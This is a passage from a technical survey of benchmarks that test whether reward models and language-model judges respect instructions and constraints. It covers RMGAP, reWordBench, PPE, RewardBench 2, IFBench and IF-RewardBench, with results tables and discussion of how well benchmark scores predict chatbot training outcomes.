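Pitis and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter reward model by fine-tuning it on about 34,000 examples, including many pairs in which opposite criteria or stories reversed the preference. Its score on the criteria test rose from 86.7% to 98.5%. That test closely resembles the training data, but the model also improved from 67.9% to 78.7% on a set of system prompts from another research group. On the request for bad examples, where lower agreement with the human votes is better, its agreement fell from 64.8% to 51.8%, but it still followed the request much less often than GPT-4 Turbo.

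*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has 1,097 items, each with four responses in different styles and four instructions, each written to suit one of the responses. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Every response is right under one instruction and wrong under the other three, so a scorer that ignores the instruction gets 50% on pairs and 25% when it has to pick the best of four.

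Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the 2025 Skywork models, scored highest of 24 evaluators on pairs, at 69.97%, and picked the right response out of four 49.16% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a general model almost thirty times its size, did about equally well, at 69.77% and 49.27%. These scores are well above chance, so the instruction affects the ranking. But by the formula above, 69.97% means that the share of pairs on which the Skywork model passes both checks is only 40 percentage points higher than the share on which it fails both. If it never failed both, the same response would win under both instructions in 60% of pairs.

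Older reward models did somewhat worse. The 2024 Skywork model of similar size scored 64.66%, and a reward model from the Tülu 3 project scored 62.68%. The Tülu chatbot trained with DPO, which starts from the same base model, scored 55.38% as an evaluator.

Language models wrote all the instructions and responses in RMGAP, and Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the data by hand, so some items may have a less clear answer than the labels imply. The responses differ in style, such as formality, length and technical detail. This makes RMGAP a good test of whether a model can favor the style a user asks for over the one it usually scores highest, but it doesn't cover requirements such as an exact number of items or a forbidden word.

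### Deleting the question

A more drastic test removes the instruction altogether. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with four reward models for mathematics, which learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect rather than from comparisons between responses. Three are process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and one is an outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution one score.

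For each problem, a language model wrote N solutions and the reward model chose one. The researchers measured how often the chosen solution was correct when the reward model received the real question, no question, or a question from another problem. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices across four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward model | N | No selection | Real question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
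|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent and that the question matters little. The Skywork rows are weak evidence for this. Deleting the question lowered the results by at most 0.4 points, but choosing among 16 solutions with the real question in view had gained only 2 to 3 points. The Llama outcome model is more informative. Selection raised its result by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 points without it, so about 70% of the benefit remained.

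The last column of the table shows that these models use the question when they are given one, which is evidence against the claim that the question matters little. A scorer that ignored the question would choose the same solutions whatever question it saw. With the wrong question, both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection at all, and the larger Skywork model lost most of its gain.

A likely explanation is that worked solutions repeat much of the question. For example, a solution that begins by multiplying 12 boxes by 8 pencils reveals the numbers in the problem. The candidates are also all a model's attempts at the same problem, so they differ mostly in whether the working contains a mistake, which a reader can often spot without the question. It would be harder to judge a letter without knowing its purpose, or a summary without knowing the word limit.

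Results on general chat fit this explanation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, and averaged each reward model's scores and the human ratings over the four responses to each instruction. With the real instructions, the correlation between the two averages was 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reward model. It fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when they replaced every instruction with one fixed sentence, such as "Please respond." So current reward models need the instruction to tell which instructions received helpful answers. The test compares averages across instructions, so it doesn't show how well the models rank responses to the same instruction.

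A model may also score badly when the instruction is missing or generic partly because its training data contained nothing like that input. Later work replaces the instruction in a more controlled way to estimate the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. A strong reaction to a wrong instruction doesn't guarantee quality either. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's comparisons, the model whose scores fell most under wrong instructions was not the one that selected the most helpful responses.

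### Changes that should make no difference

The opposite kind of test changes the wording in ways that should not affect the ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench pairs and ran ten leading evaluators on them. Some changes imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and text passed through speech recognition. Others are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or writing the instruction in a simple letter-substitution cipher. A third group applies to particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

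One instruction is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. The right response is "Dolphin and shark", and the wrong one lists three kinds of animal. Rewording the instruction to say "that inhabit the sea" shouldn't change the ranking of the two responses.

All ten evaluators lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on the harsher changes. The scalar reward model that was best on the original pairs was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, evidently because it had learned to reward the box.

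That example has nothing to do with the instruction, which shows a limit of using reWordBench to test instruction following. Most of its changes alter both the instruction and the responses, so when accuracy drops, we can't tell which change caused it. The drop does show that the model is brittle, and a brittle model can't follow instructions reliably, but the cause may lie entirely in how the model processes responses.

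Wu and colleagues also tried a repair. They had a language model paraphrase each training response y into ỹ, and trained a reward model to minimize the average of

( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

where s is the human rating of the response. The first part pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and α, which they set to 10, controls how much that matters. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the reWordBench changes.

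| RewardBench category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, the drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. Slightly more than half of that improvement comes from a lower score on the original pairs, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise in accuracy on the changed pairs. The training also helped with changes it had not included, such as typos. Oddly, it hardly helped with paraphrases on Chat Hard, where the drop went from 6.6 points to 6.4.

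The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and in some experiments trained a chatbot on the chosen responses. Responses obtained with the paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, judged the comparisons, so human ratings would be a useful check.

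Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the responses, because paraphrasing the instructions had worked less well in early trials. Their method therefore trains a model to be less sensitive to how a response is worded, but does not directly train it to tell one instruction from another.

RMGAP rewords only the instruction, using three versions of each request. The top Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three versions 57.95% of the time. Qwen3-235B, which matched it on accuracy, did so 16.34% of the time when it wrote out a full ranking. The measure is strict because it counts a swap between two wrong responses as a failure, but rephrasing a request would often change either model's ranking.

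Some details in an instruction should also not affect the score. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) made pairs of instructions that differ only in the race or gender they mention. A Skywork reward model scored the same response higher when the instruction mentioned a white or male person. As in the colours table, an equal bonus for every response would not affect the choice between answers to one instruction. But the bonus was larger for responses that a language model had written for the white or male versions, so the detail also affected how responses scored relative to each other.

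### A score that has to use the instruction

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes FLIP, a method whose reward depends on the instruction by design. FLIP shows a small language model only the response and asks it to guess the instruction. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, so a polished answer to the wrong question should lead to a wrong guess and a low reward.

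Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench 2 with 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the category for staying on topic, which follows LLMBar's approach, FLIP averaged 59.6%. They also tried three methods that used the same models as judges, and the best of these averaged 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

In the category for precise instruction following, FLIP averaged 23.3%, slightly below chance, and the best judging method averaged 18.0%. If a user asks for a poem about rain without the letter "e", FLIP will guess the instruction "write a poem about rain" whether or not the poem follows the rule. FLIP can detect that a response belongs to a request, which is also most of what Contrast Instructions measures, but not whether the response meets each requirement.

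## Tests whose labels come from a program that checks the constraint

A short computer program can check whether a poem avoids the letter "e". Researchers call such a requirement a verifiable constraint. Other examples are word limits, required or forbidden keywords, and formats such as bullet points or JSON (a standard layout for data). For each constraint, a programmer writes a function that takes a response and returns true or false. For "use at least 300 words", the function splits the text at the spaces and checks whether there are at least 300 pieces. It can then label any number of responses with almost no extra work, and it always gives the same text the same label.

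The best-known collection is IFEval, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes as having about 540 instructions and 25 types of constraint. It is usually used to test chatbots, but its checking functions can also supply labels for testing a reward model. If one response passes the check and another fails, the reward model should score the first one higher.

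A checker also labels each response on its own, so a response that passes a correct check has met the constraint regardless of the alternative. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) criticises LLMBar because a preference for one response over another doesn't establish that the preferred one follows the instruction.

### Thirty-two responses to one instruction

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used IFEval this way in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They drew 500 IFEval instructions at random for each of four chatbots, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini, and had the chatbot answer each instruction 32 times. They generally dropped instructions for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses passed the checks. They kept 128 instructions for each chatbot, 512 in all, though the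 same instruction can appear with more than one chatbot.

The passing and failing responses come from the same chatbot, so they should be about equally well written. The failures are mistakes the chatbot made on its own rather than errors inserted for the test. Frick and colleagues also began every instruction with the sentence "It is extremely important that you follow all instructions exactly", so an evaluator has little reason to treat a broken constraint as a minor flaw.

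PPE measures accuracy on five sampled pairs for each instruction, each pair with one passing and one failing response. It has four more parts with checkable answers, built the same way from other tests. The table shows accuracy in percent on IFEval and three of those parts.

| Evaluator | IFEval constraints | Mathematics | General knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 64 | 73 | 67 | 44 |
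| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 63 | 65 | 70 | 49 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 62 | 79 | 77 | 68 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 70 | 64 | 52 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 58 | 71 | 66 | 54 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54 | 63 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge model) | 58 | 86 | 81 | 54 |
| Rule that prefers the longer response | 52 | 50 | 48 | 31 |

Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 91.4% on Chat Hard but 54% here, barely more than the rule that prefers the longer response. The best reward model was one of the smallest. The standard error is between 1 and 2 percentage points, depending on how much the five pairs for an instruction resemble each other, so the difference between 54% and 64% is real but the order of the top four isn't reliable. Coding was about as hard for these models as IFEval, so constraints are not their only weakness.

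Frick and colleagues also had each reward model choose among up to 32 responses. Every instruction has at least one passing response among the 32, so a perfect evaluator would always find one. Choosing at random would succeed at most 54% of the time. The best average success rate any reward model reached on IFEval, at any number of candidates, was 65.8%, so the chosen response still broke a constraint in about a third of cases.

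### One right response among four

RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following category has 160 instructions. Malik and colleagues took real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and added a constraint to each, such as "Answer without the letter u". They checked by hand that the constraint made sense for the request, since a rule about naming variables, for example, suits only a programming question. A strong chatbot then answered the requests, and functions checked whether each response met the constraint. Each item has one response that meets the constraint and three that don't.

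All four responses in an item come from the same chatbot, which Malik and colleagues found kept their quality largely equal. This matters because it isn't clear whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than an excellent one that misses it. The researchers also removed constraints that clearly made the writing worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

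The measure is the share of items in which the right response gets the highest score of the four:

accuracy = average of 1[ r(x, y⁺) > max( r(x, y₁⁻), r(x, y₂⁻), r(x, y₃⁻) ) ]

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. The right response has to beat all three wrong ones. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of these items right.

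When a reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, its errors on the three comparisons overlap, because a single low score for the right response can lose all three. A random choice among four responses succeeds 25% of the time, whereas three independent coin flips would all succeed only 12.5% of the time. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal width, 80% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 61% among four, and 40% among four corresponds to about 64% on pairs.

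The table shows results from June 2025, in percent. Focus is the category for staying on topic.

| Evaluator | Precise instruction following | Focus | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 97.6 | 68.8 | 63.9 | 91.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 96.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 41.9 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3 | 93.2 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
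| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 95.4 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge model) | 55.3 | 86.7 | 65.7 | 81.1 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge model) | 41.9 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o (judge model) | 33.1 | 72.9 | 56.8 | 62.3 | 86.2 |

Precise instruction following was the hardest category for every evaluator in the table. The reward models did better than guessing, with scores roughly what one would expect from the PPE results. With 160 items, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is too large to rank the five reward models against each other in this category.

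The gap between the first two columns is more informative, because it shows that a reward model can almost always tell which response belongs to the request and still miss most of the broken constraints. The two skills also respond differently to training data. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models, many from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 chatbot. When they replaced the Tülu comparisons with Skywork's, the best score on Focus rose from 71.3% to 93.7%, while precise instruction following went from 35.6% to 37.5%, a difference of three items. Using a larger model didn't improve precise instruction following either. Trained on both datasets, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 44.4% with 8 billion parameters and 41.9% with 70 billion.

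The 67.8% that the best 2025 Skywork model later reached is therefore a large improvement. It corresponds to about 84% on pairs under the bell-curve assumption, but the model still chooses a response that breaks the constraint in about a third of items. Researchers still use these tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) uses both RewardBench 2 and PPE.

### How many constraints the wrong response breaks

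*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a set of 444 pairs. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced a different benchmark with the same name. The second IFBench has 58 types of constraint and tests chatbots, so its scores don't measure how well a reward model performs.

Peng and colleagues started from 500 short requests and had GPT-4o add three to five constraints to each and work them into the wording. After they removed instructions with contradictions, 444 remained. GPT-4o answered each one eight times. Each pair contains a right response, which meets every constraint, and a wrong one, which breaks at least one.

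The labels are less certain than those in the other two sets because some constraints concern style or content, such as a humorous tone or a limit on the topic, which no simple program can check. The paper says only that "automated verification" selected the right responses. GPT-4o presumably judged at least the constraints that code can't check, since the researchers used it to construct all the items.

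The set does show how accuracy depends on the size of the failure. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Evaluator | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133 pairs) | One broken (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2 | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, retrained | 78.7 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
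| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o (judge model) | 85.1 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| o3-mini (judge model) | 81.9 | 76.3 | 64.6 |

Most reward models can identify the wrong response when it breaks several constraints. When it breaks only one, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM is statistically indistinguishable from chance, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. This is a problem for training because a chatbot that already follows most instructions will produce many pairs of responses that differ by a single constraint.

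GPT-4o may have scored 54.4% because it is much better at checking constraints one by one than at comparing whole responses, or because many of the labels are wrong. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Giving the reward model a checker

Peng and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which they call agentic reward modeling. It adds the results of separate checks to an ordinary reward score:

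r(x, y) = λ r₀(x, y) + Σ wᵢ aᵢ(x, y)

Here r₀ is the score from the ordinary reward model, each aᵢ is the result of one type of check, and λ and wᵢ are weights. In their version, RewardAgent, a language model first reads the instruction and decides whether it calls for a check of facts, of constraints, or both. For constraints, the system then works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the constraints in the instruction that code can check.
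2. It writes a Python function for each one, and rewrites any function that crashes.
3. The computer runs the functions on the response. The result is the share of constraints met.

Unlike IFEval, this method doesn't need a programmer to write a checking function in advance. The researchers set all the weights to 1, which worked with ArmoRM as the ordinary reward model. Those weights wouldn't work with every model. Skywork's scores for the two forest sentences differed by 25 points, so a check worth at most 1 point would hardly affect its rankings.

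With GPT-4o mini writing the functions, RewardAgent ranked 75.5% of the IFBench pairs correctly. On pairs where only one constraint was broken, it reached 78.0%, compared with 59.5% for ArmoRM. Replacing the constraint check with a score that GPT-4o mini gave after only reading the response lowered overall accuracy to 60.4%.

That comparison helps explain why reward models do badly on these tests. GPT-4o mini could identify the constraints and write code to check them, but it was much worse at judging the same responses by reading them. Counting words or finding a forbidden letter is hard for a model that reads text as tokens and has to judge it without working through it. So a model may score low on verifiable constraints because it fails to notice violations, even if it gives the constraints plenty of weight. On LLMBar, a low score more often reflects a preference for polished responses.

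The 75.5% could be inflated if GPT-4o labelled the pairs partly by writing and running similar checks, because RewardAgent could then share GPT-4o's mistakes and score higher for it. A training experiment avoids this problem, because its final test used IFEval's own functions. Peng and colleagues had Zephyr-7B, a small chatbot, write eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, then trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored ones. Its IFEval score rose from 43.3% to 52.7% when ArmoRM scored the responses, and to 58.2% when RewardAgent did, using smaller open models for the checks. When they trained it on existing responses from other chatbots instead, RewardAgent's advantage nearly disappeared, with 59.4% against ArmoRM's 58.6%.

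### Whether the scores predict better chatbots

Developers use these benchmarks to choose a reward model without doing a full training run. Frick and colleagues tested whether that works. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 instructions, and used nine reward models to pick the chosen and rejected responses. They then ran DPO on each reward model's selections, which produced nine chatbots that differed only in the reward model used. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the chatbots without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

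The chatbots' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of about 9 points either way. The original Llama was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement users could detect.

Among PPE's measures, accuracy on its separate set of human votes predicted the ratings best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the ratings better than its average score, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model. Among these top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

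In the published scores for the nine models, accuracy on the verifiable constraints in IFEval correlated only weakly with the ratings, at about 0.16, compared with 0.75 for mathematics. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the true correlation for IFEval could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7. The ratings also came from a popularity vote, so a chatbot could have become better at keeping to word limits without winning more votes. Nobody measured whether the chatbots improved in this way.

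The qualities people vote for can differ a good deal from those measured by a benchmark with objective answers. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on various public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes agreed with 69.4% of PPE's human votes but scored only 52.2% on RewardBench 2. A model trained on a data mixture from the OLMo 2 project agreed with fewer of the votes, 63.1%, but scored 66.7% on RewardBench 2.

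In a larger study, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The models' average results across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N. The correlation was lower for IFEval alone. All the responses came from one fairly weak chatbot, the Tülu 3 8B model before any preference training. The researchers had tried stronger chatbots, but so many of the 16 responses were right that the choice mattered little.

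They then used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column of the table gives the chatbot's average score on nine tests after training, compared with 54.1 before. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Reward model's starting point | Training comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
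|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, deliberately spoiled | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward models in the first two rows differ by 18 points on the benchmark, but their results after PPO are nearly the same. A very low score predicted a bad chatbot, but above about 50, a higher score made no further difference for reward models that shared the policy's origins. Most surprisingly, the reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at choosing among responses, yet it barely improved the policy.

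Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 share a base model but were trained differently afterwards, and that was enough to spoil the result. A Llama-based reward model trained only on Tülu comparisons reached 56.4 after PPO, so the choice of data wasn't the whole cause. They recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own chatbot instead of downloading the finished reward model.

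The experiment used only one policy and one algorithm, so it can't show how general the effect is. But theory also gives a reason not to expect accuracy to predict training results closely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways. For example, a mistake about responses that the policy rarely produces may do very little harm.

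### What a program can't check

A checking function tests only whether a response meets one stated requirement. Suppose a company asks for an apology to a customer in under 100 words, without the word "refund". An 80-word response about the weather would pass both checks. PPE and RewardBench 2 make irrelevant responses less likely by taking all the responses to an instruction from one chatbot, which will usually have attempted the request. But an irrelevant response could still pass, and a reward model that rightly preferred a relevant one that failed the check could lose a point.

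Even simple checking functions involve choices. To check a word limit, a programmer has to decide whether "well-known" is one word or two, and whether a title counts. A response near the limit can then get a label that a reasonable reader would dispute.

The constraints are also a biased sample of what people ask for, because researchers chose ones that are easy to check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* acknowledges that many constraints in real use have no easily verifiable answer, and that its own can seem contrived. Few users ask for an answer without the letter "u". A reward model could fail at that and still recognise well whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old, which matters to far more people. It could also learn to count words and remain poor at judging tone.

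FollowBench, a test for chatbots, includes constraints on content, situation and style, and uses a strong language model to decide whether a response meets them. An evaluator tested against such labels may be marked correct when it makes the same mistakes as that model. Wen and colleagues avoided this by having people label the constraints that code couldn't check.

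## Tests labelled by people, constraint by constraint

IF-RewardBench, the test by Wen and colleagues, includes constraints that a program can't check, such as whether a response sounds like Churchill near the end of the Second World War or whether an article has the style of magical realism. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, with yes-or-no labels for whether each response meets each constraint in its instruction. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and 247 include a system prompt. An instruction has 5.4 constraints on average.

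### Labelling the responses

Wen and colleagues gathered about 24,600 instructions, mostly from 14 benchmarks and an online chat service. They also had a language model add constraints to some simple requests. Language models scored the pool for quality and complexity, and people removed instructions that were ambiguous or unreasonable. Where an instruction had no checklist, a language model drafted one, and annotators corrected the checklists.

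One of sixteen chatbots wrote all eight responses to each instruction. Using a single chatbot per instruction, as in RewardBench 2, keeps the responses similar in style and writing quality. Checking programs from the source benchmarks labelled the responses to 218 instructions, about a quarter of the total. For the others, two people judged each response independently. A third person rechecked every disagreement and about one in three of the remaining labels. Half of the 22 annotators had studied computer science, and the rest came from fields such as literature and economics.

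The researchers then turned the labels into preferences. They counted response v as better than response u only if

jᵥₖ ≥ jᵤₖ for every constraint k, and jᵥₖ > jᵤₖ for at least one k

where j is 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Economists call this Pareto dominance. It avoids having to decide whether missing a word limit is worse than getting the tone wrong.

Two annotators reviewed each resulting preference, and the researchers kept the 9,145 (71.2%) that both accepted. Annotators were to reject a preference if both responses broke the same constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly, or if the supposedly worse response was better written or formatted. A preference for polish is therefore less likely to explain low scores on IF-RewardBench than on LLMBar's Adversarial set, which sought out pairs whose worse response was more polished. The better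 response is longer in 49.35% of the pairs in IF-RewardBench, so length doesn't indicate which response is better.

### Scoring a ranking

Suppose an instruction has three constraints and four responses with these labels:

| Response | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Constraint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four preferences are valid: A over B, A over C, A over D, and B over D. The rule gives no preference between B and C, because each meets a constraint that the other breaks. The same is true of C and D, even though C meets two constraints and D only one.

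Now suppose an evaluator ranks the responses B, A, C, D. It gets A over B wrong and the other three right. The Kendall correlation is the difference between the two counts, divided by their total:

τ = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong) = (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5

A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Wen and colleagues used a version called τ_b, which adjusts for ties. Without ties, the share of preferences an evaluator gets right is (1 + τ) / 2, so a score of 0.5 means it gets 75% right.

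### Reward models and judge models

In the main test for reward models, the evaluator receives the instruction and the responses but no checklist. The reward models scored each response. The judge models compared every possible pair, and Wen and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking using Elo ratings. The table gives Kendall correlations, and the last column is their unweighted average across the three types of instruction.

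| Evaluator | Single request | Several turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (judge model) | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini (judge model) | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (judge model) | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar reward model) | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-3-32B (judge model) | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.129 |
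| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (scalar reward model) | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B (generative reward model) | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (judge model) | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 | 0.054 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (scalar reward model) | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The best dedicated reward model, one of the 2025 Skywork models, scored 0.133, which means it got about 57% of the preferences right. Gemini 3 Flash got about 76% right. With system prompts, all the dedicated models scored close to zero.

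Training on comparisons seems to help somewhat at a given size, although Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalize poorly. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a judge of the same family and size, which scored 0.000. The 70-billion-parameter reward model also did better than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The judges with a large lead over the reward models are much stronger models. A judge also makes 28 comparisons to rank eight responses, while a reward model produces only eight scores.

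A strong judge doesn't have to be a large proprietary model. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the openly available Qwen3.5-27B on the same task, and it scored 0.411. They then gave it a written grading procedure and resources, such as checklists and checking tools, that it could open when a request needed them. Its score rose to 0.524, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's.

Chen and colleagues also compared evaluators on RewardBench 2 as a whole. The Skywork reward model scored 84.1%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1% without the extra resources. A developer choosing by overall score would pick the Skywork model, even though it is much worse than the same Qwen judge at ranking responses by how well they follow instructions.

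### System prompts that contradict the user

Conflicts between the system prompt and the user's request largely explain the near-zero scores with system prompts. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. By the usual convention, the system prompt has priority, so the labels favour the one-sentence response. GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.6, another judge, chose the other response. GLM-4.6's justification was that the user's latest, more specific request should count for more.

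Fifty of the 247 instructions with system prompts come from IHEval, a benchmark full of such conflicts. On these 50 instructions, the Skywork model scored −0.489, which means it got about a quarter of the preferences right. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.161, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.211.

If every instruction counts equally in the average, the Skywork model and the 70-billion-parameter reward model must each have scored about 0.17 on the other 197 instructions, which is close to their scores on the other types of instruction. Both models are poor at ranking these responses, but a system prompt doesn't make them much worse unless it contradicts the user.

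A score far below zero also shows that the instruction affects the evaluator's choice. The evaluator usually prefers the response that does what the user asked, so its error is in whose request it puts first. That could matter a good deal to a company whose system prompt tells a chatbot to refuse certain requests.

### How much the grading procedure explains

Wen and colleagues told their judges to put instruction following first, so part of the judges' lead over scalar reward models could come from the prompt. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how much such choices matter. They ran all 375 combinations of 25 openly available models and 15 grading procedures on four sets of pairs with human labels. Two were the Natural and Adversarial parts of LLMBar, and the third came from MT-Bench. The fourth, InstruSum, has 411 pairs of summaries, each written to meet a specific request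 about a news article.

Accuracy depended far more on the model than on the procedure. The models' average accuracy across all procedures ranged from 50.3% to 84.2%, while the procedures' average across all models ranged only from 60.8% to 67.9%. A plain prompt with rules like those Zeng and colleagues used scored 66.2%. The best procedure, in which the judge analyses each response separately before comparing the two, added 1.7 points. Simulated debates between several judges lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't help.

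Procedures that worked on ordinary pairs could fail on misleading ones. When the judge compared the responses on several aspects of quality in turn, it had the best average on LLMBar's Natural pairs, 77.1% against 74.7% with the plain prompt. On the Adversarial pairs, it scored 42.3%, against 53.5% with the plain prompt. A likely reason is that each extra aspect gives the judge another reason to prefer a polished response.

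Liu, Shi and colleagues also tried the prompts from three popular chat benchmarks. With GPT-4o as the judge, the worst of these prompts scored 81.1%, compared with 85.7% for the plain prompt. A bad prompt can therefore lower the score by several points, but the prompt probably explains only part of the roughly 19-point accuracy gap between Gemini 3 Flash and the Skywork model on IF-RewardBench.

The same study included two reward models. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the judges using the plain prompt.

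| Evaluator | LLMBar Natural | LLMBar Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge model) | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (judge model) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.0 | 84.6 | 75.5 | 69.3 |
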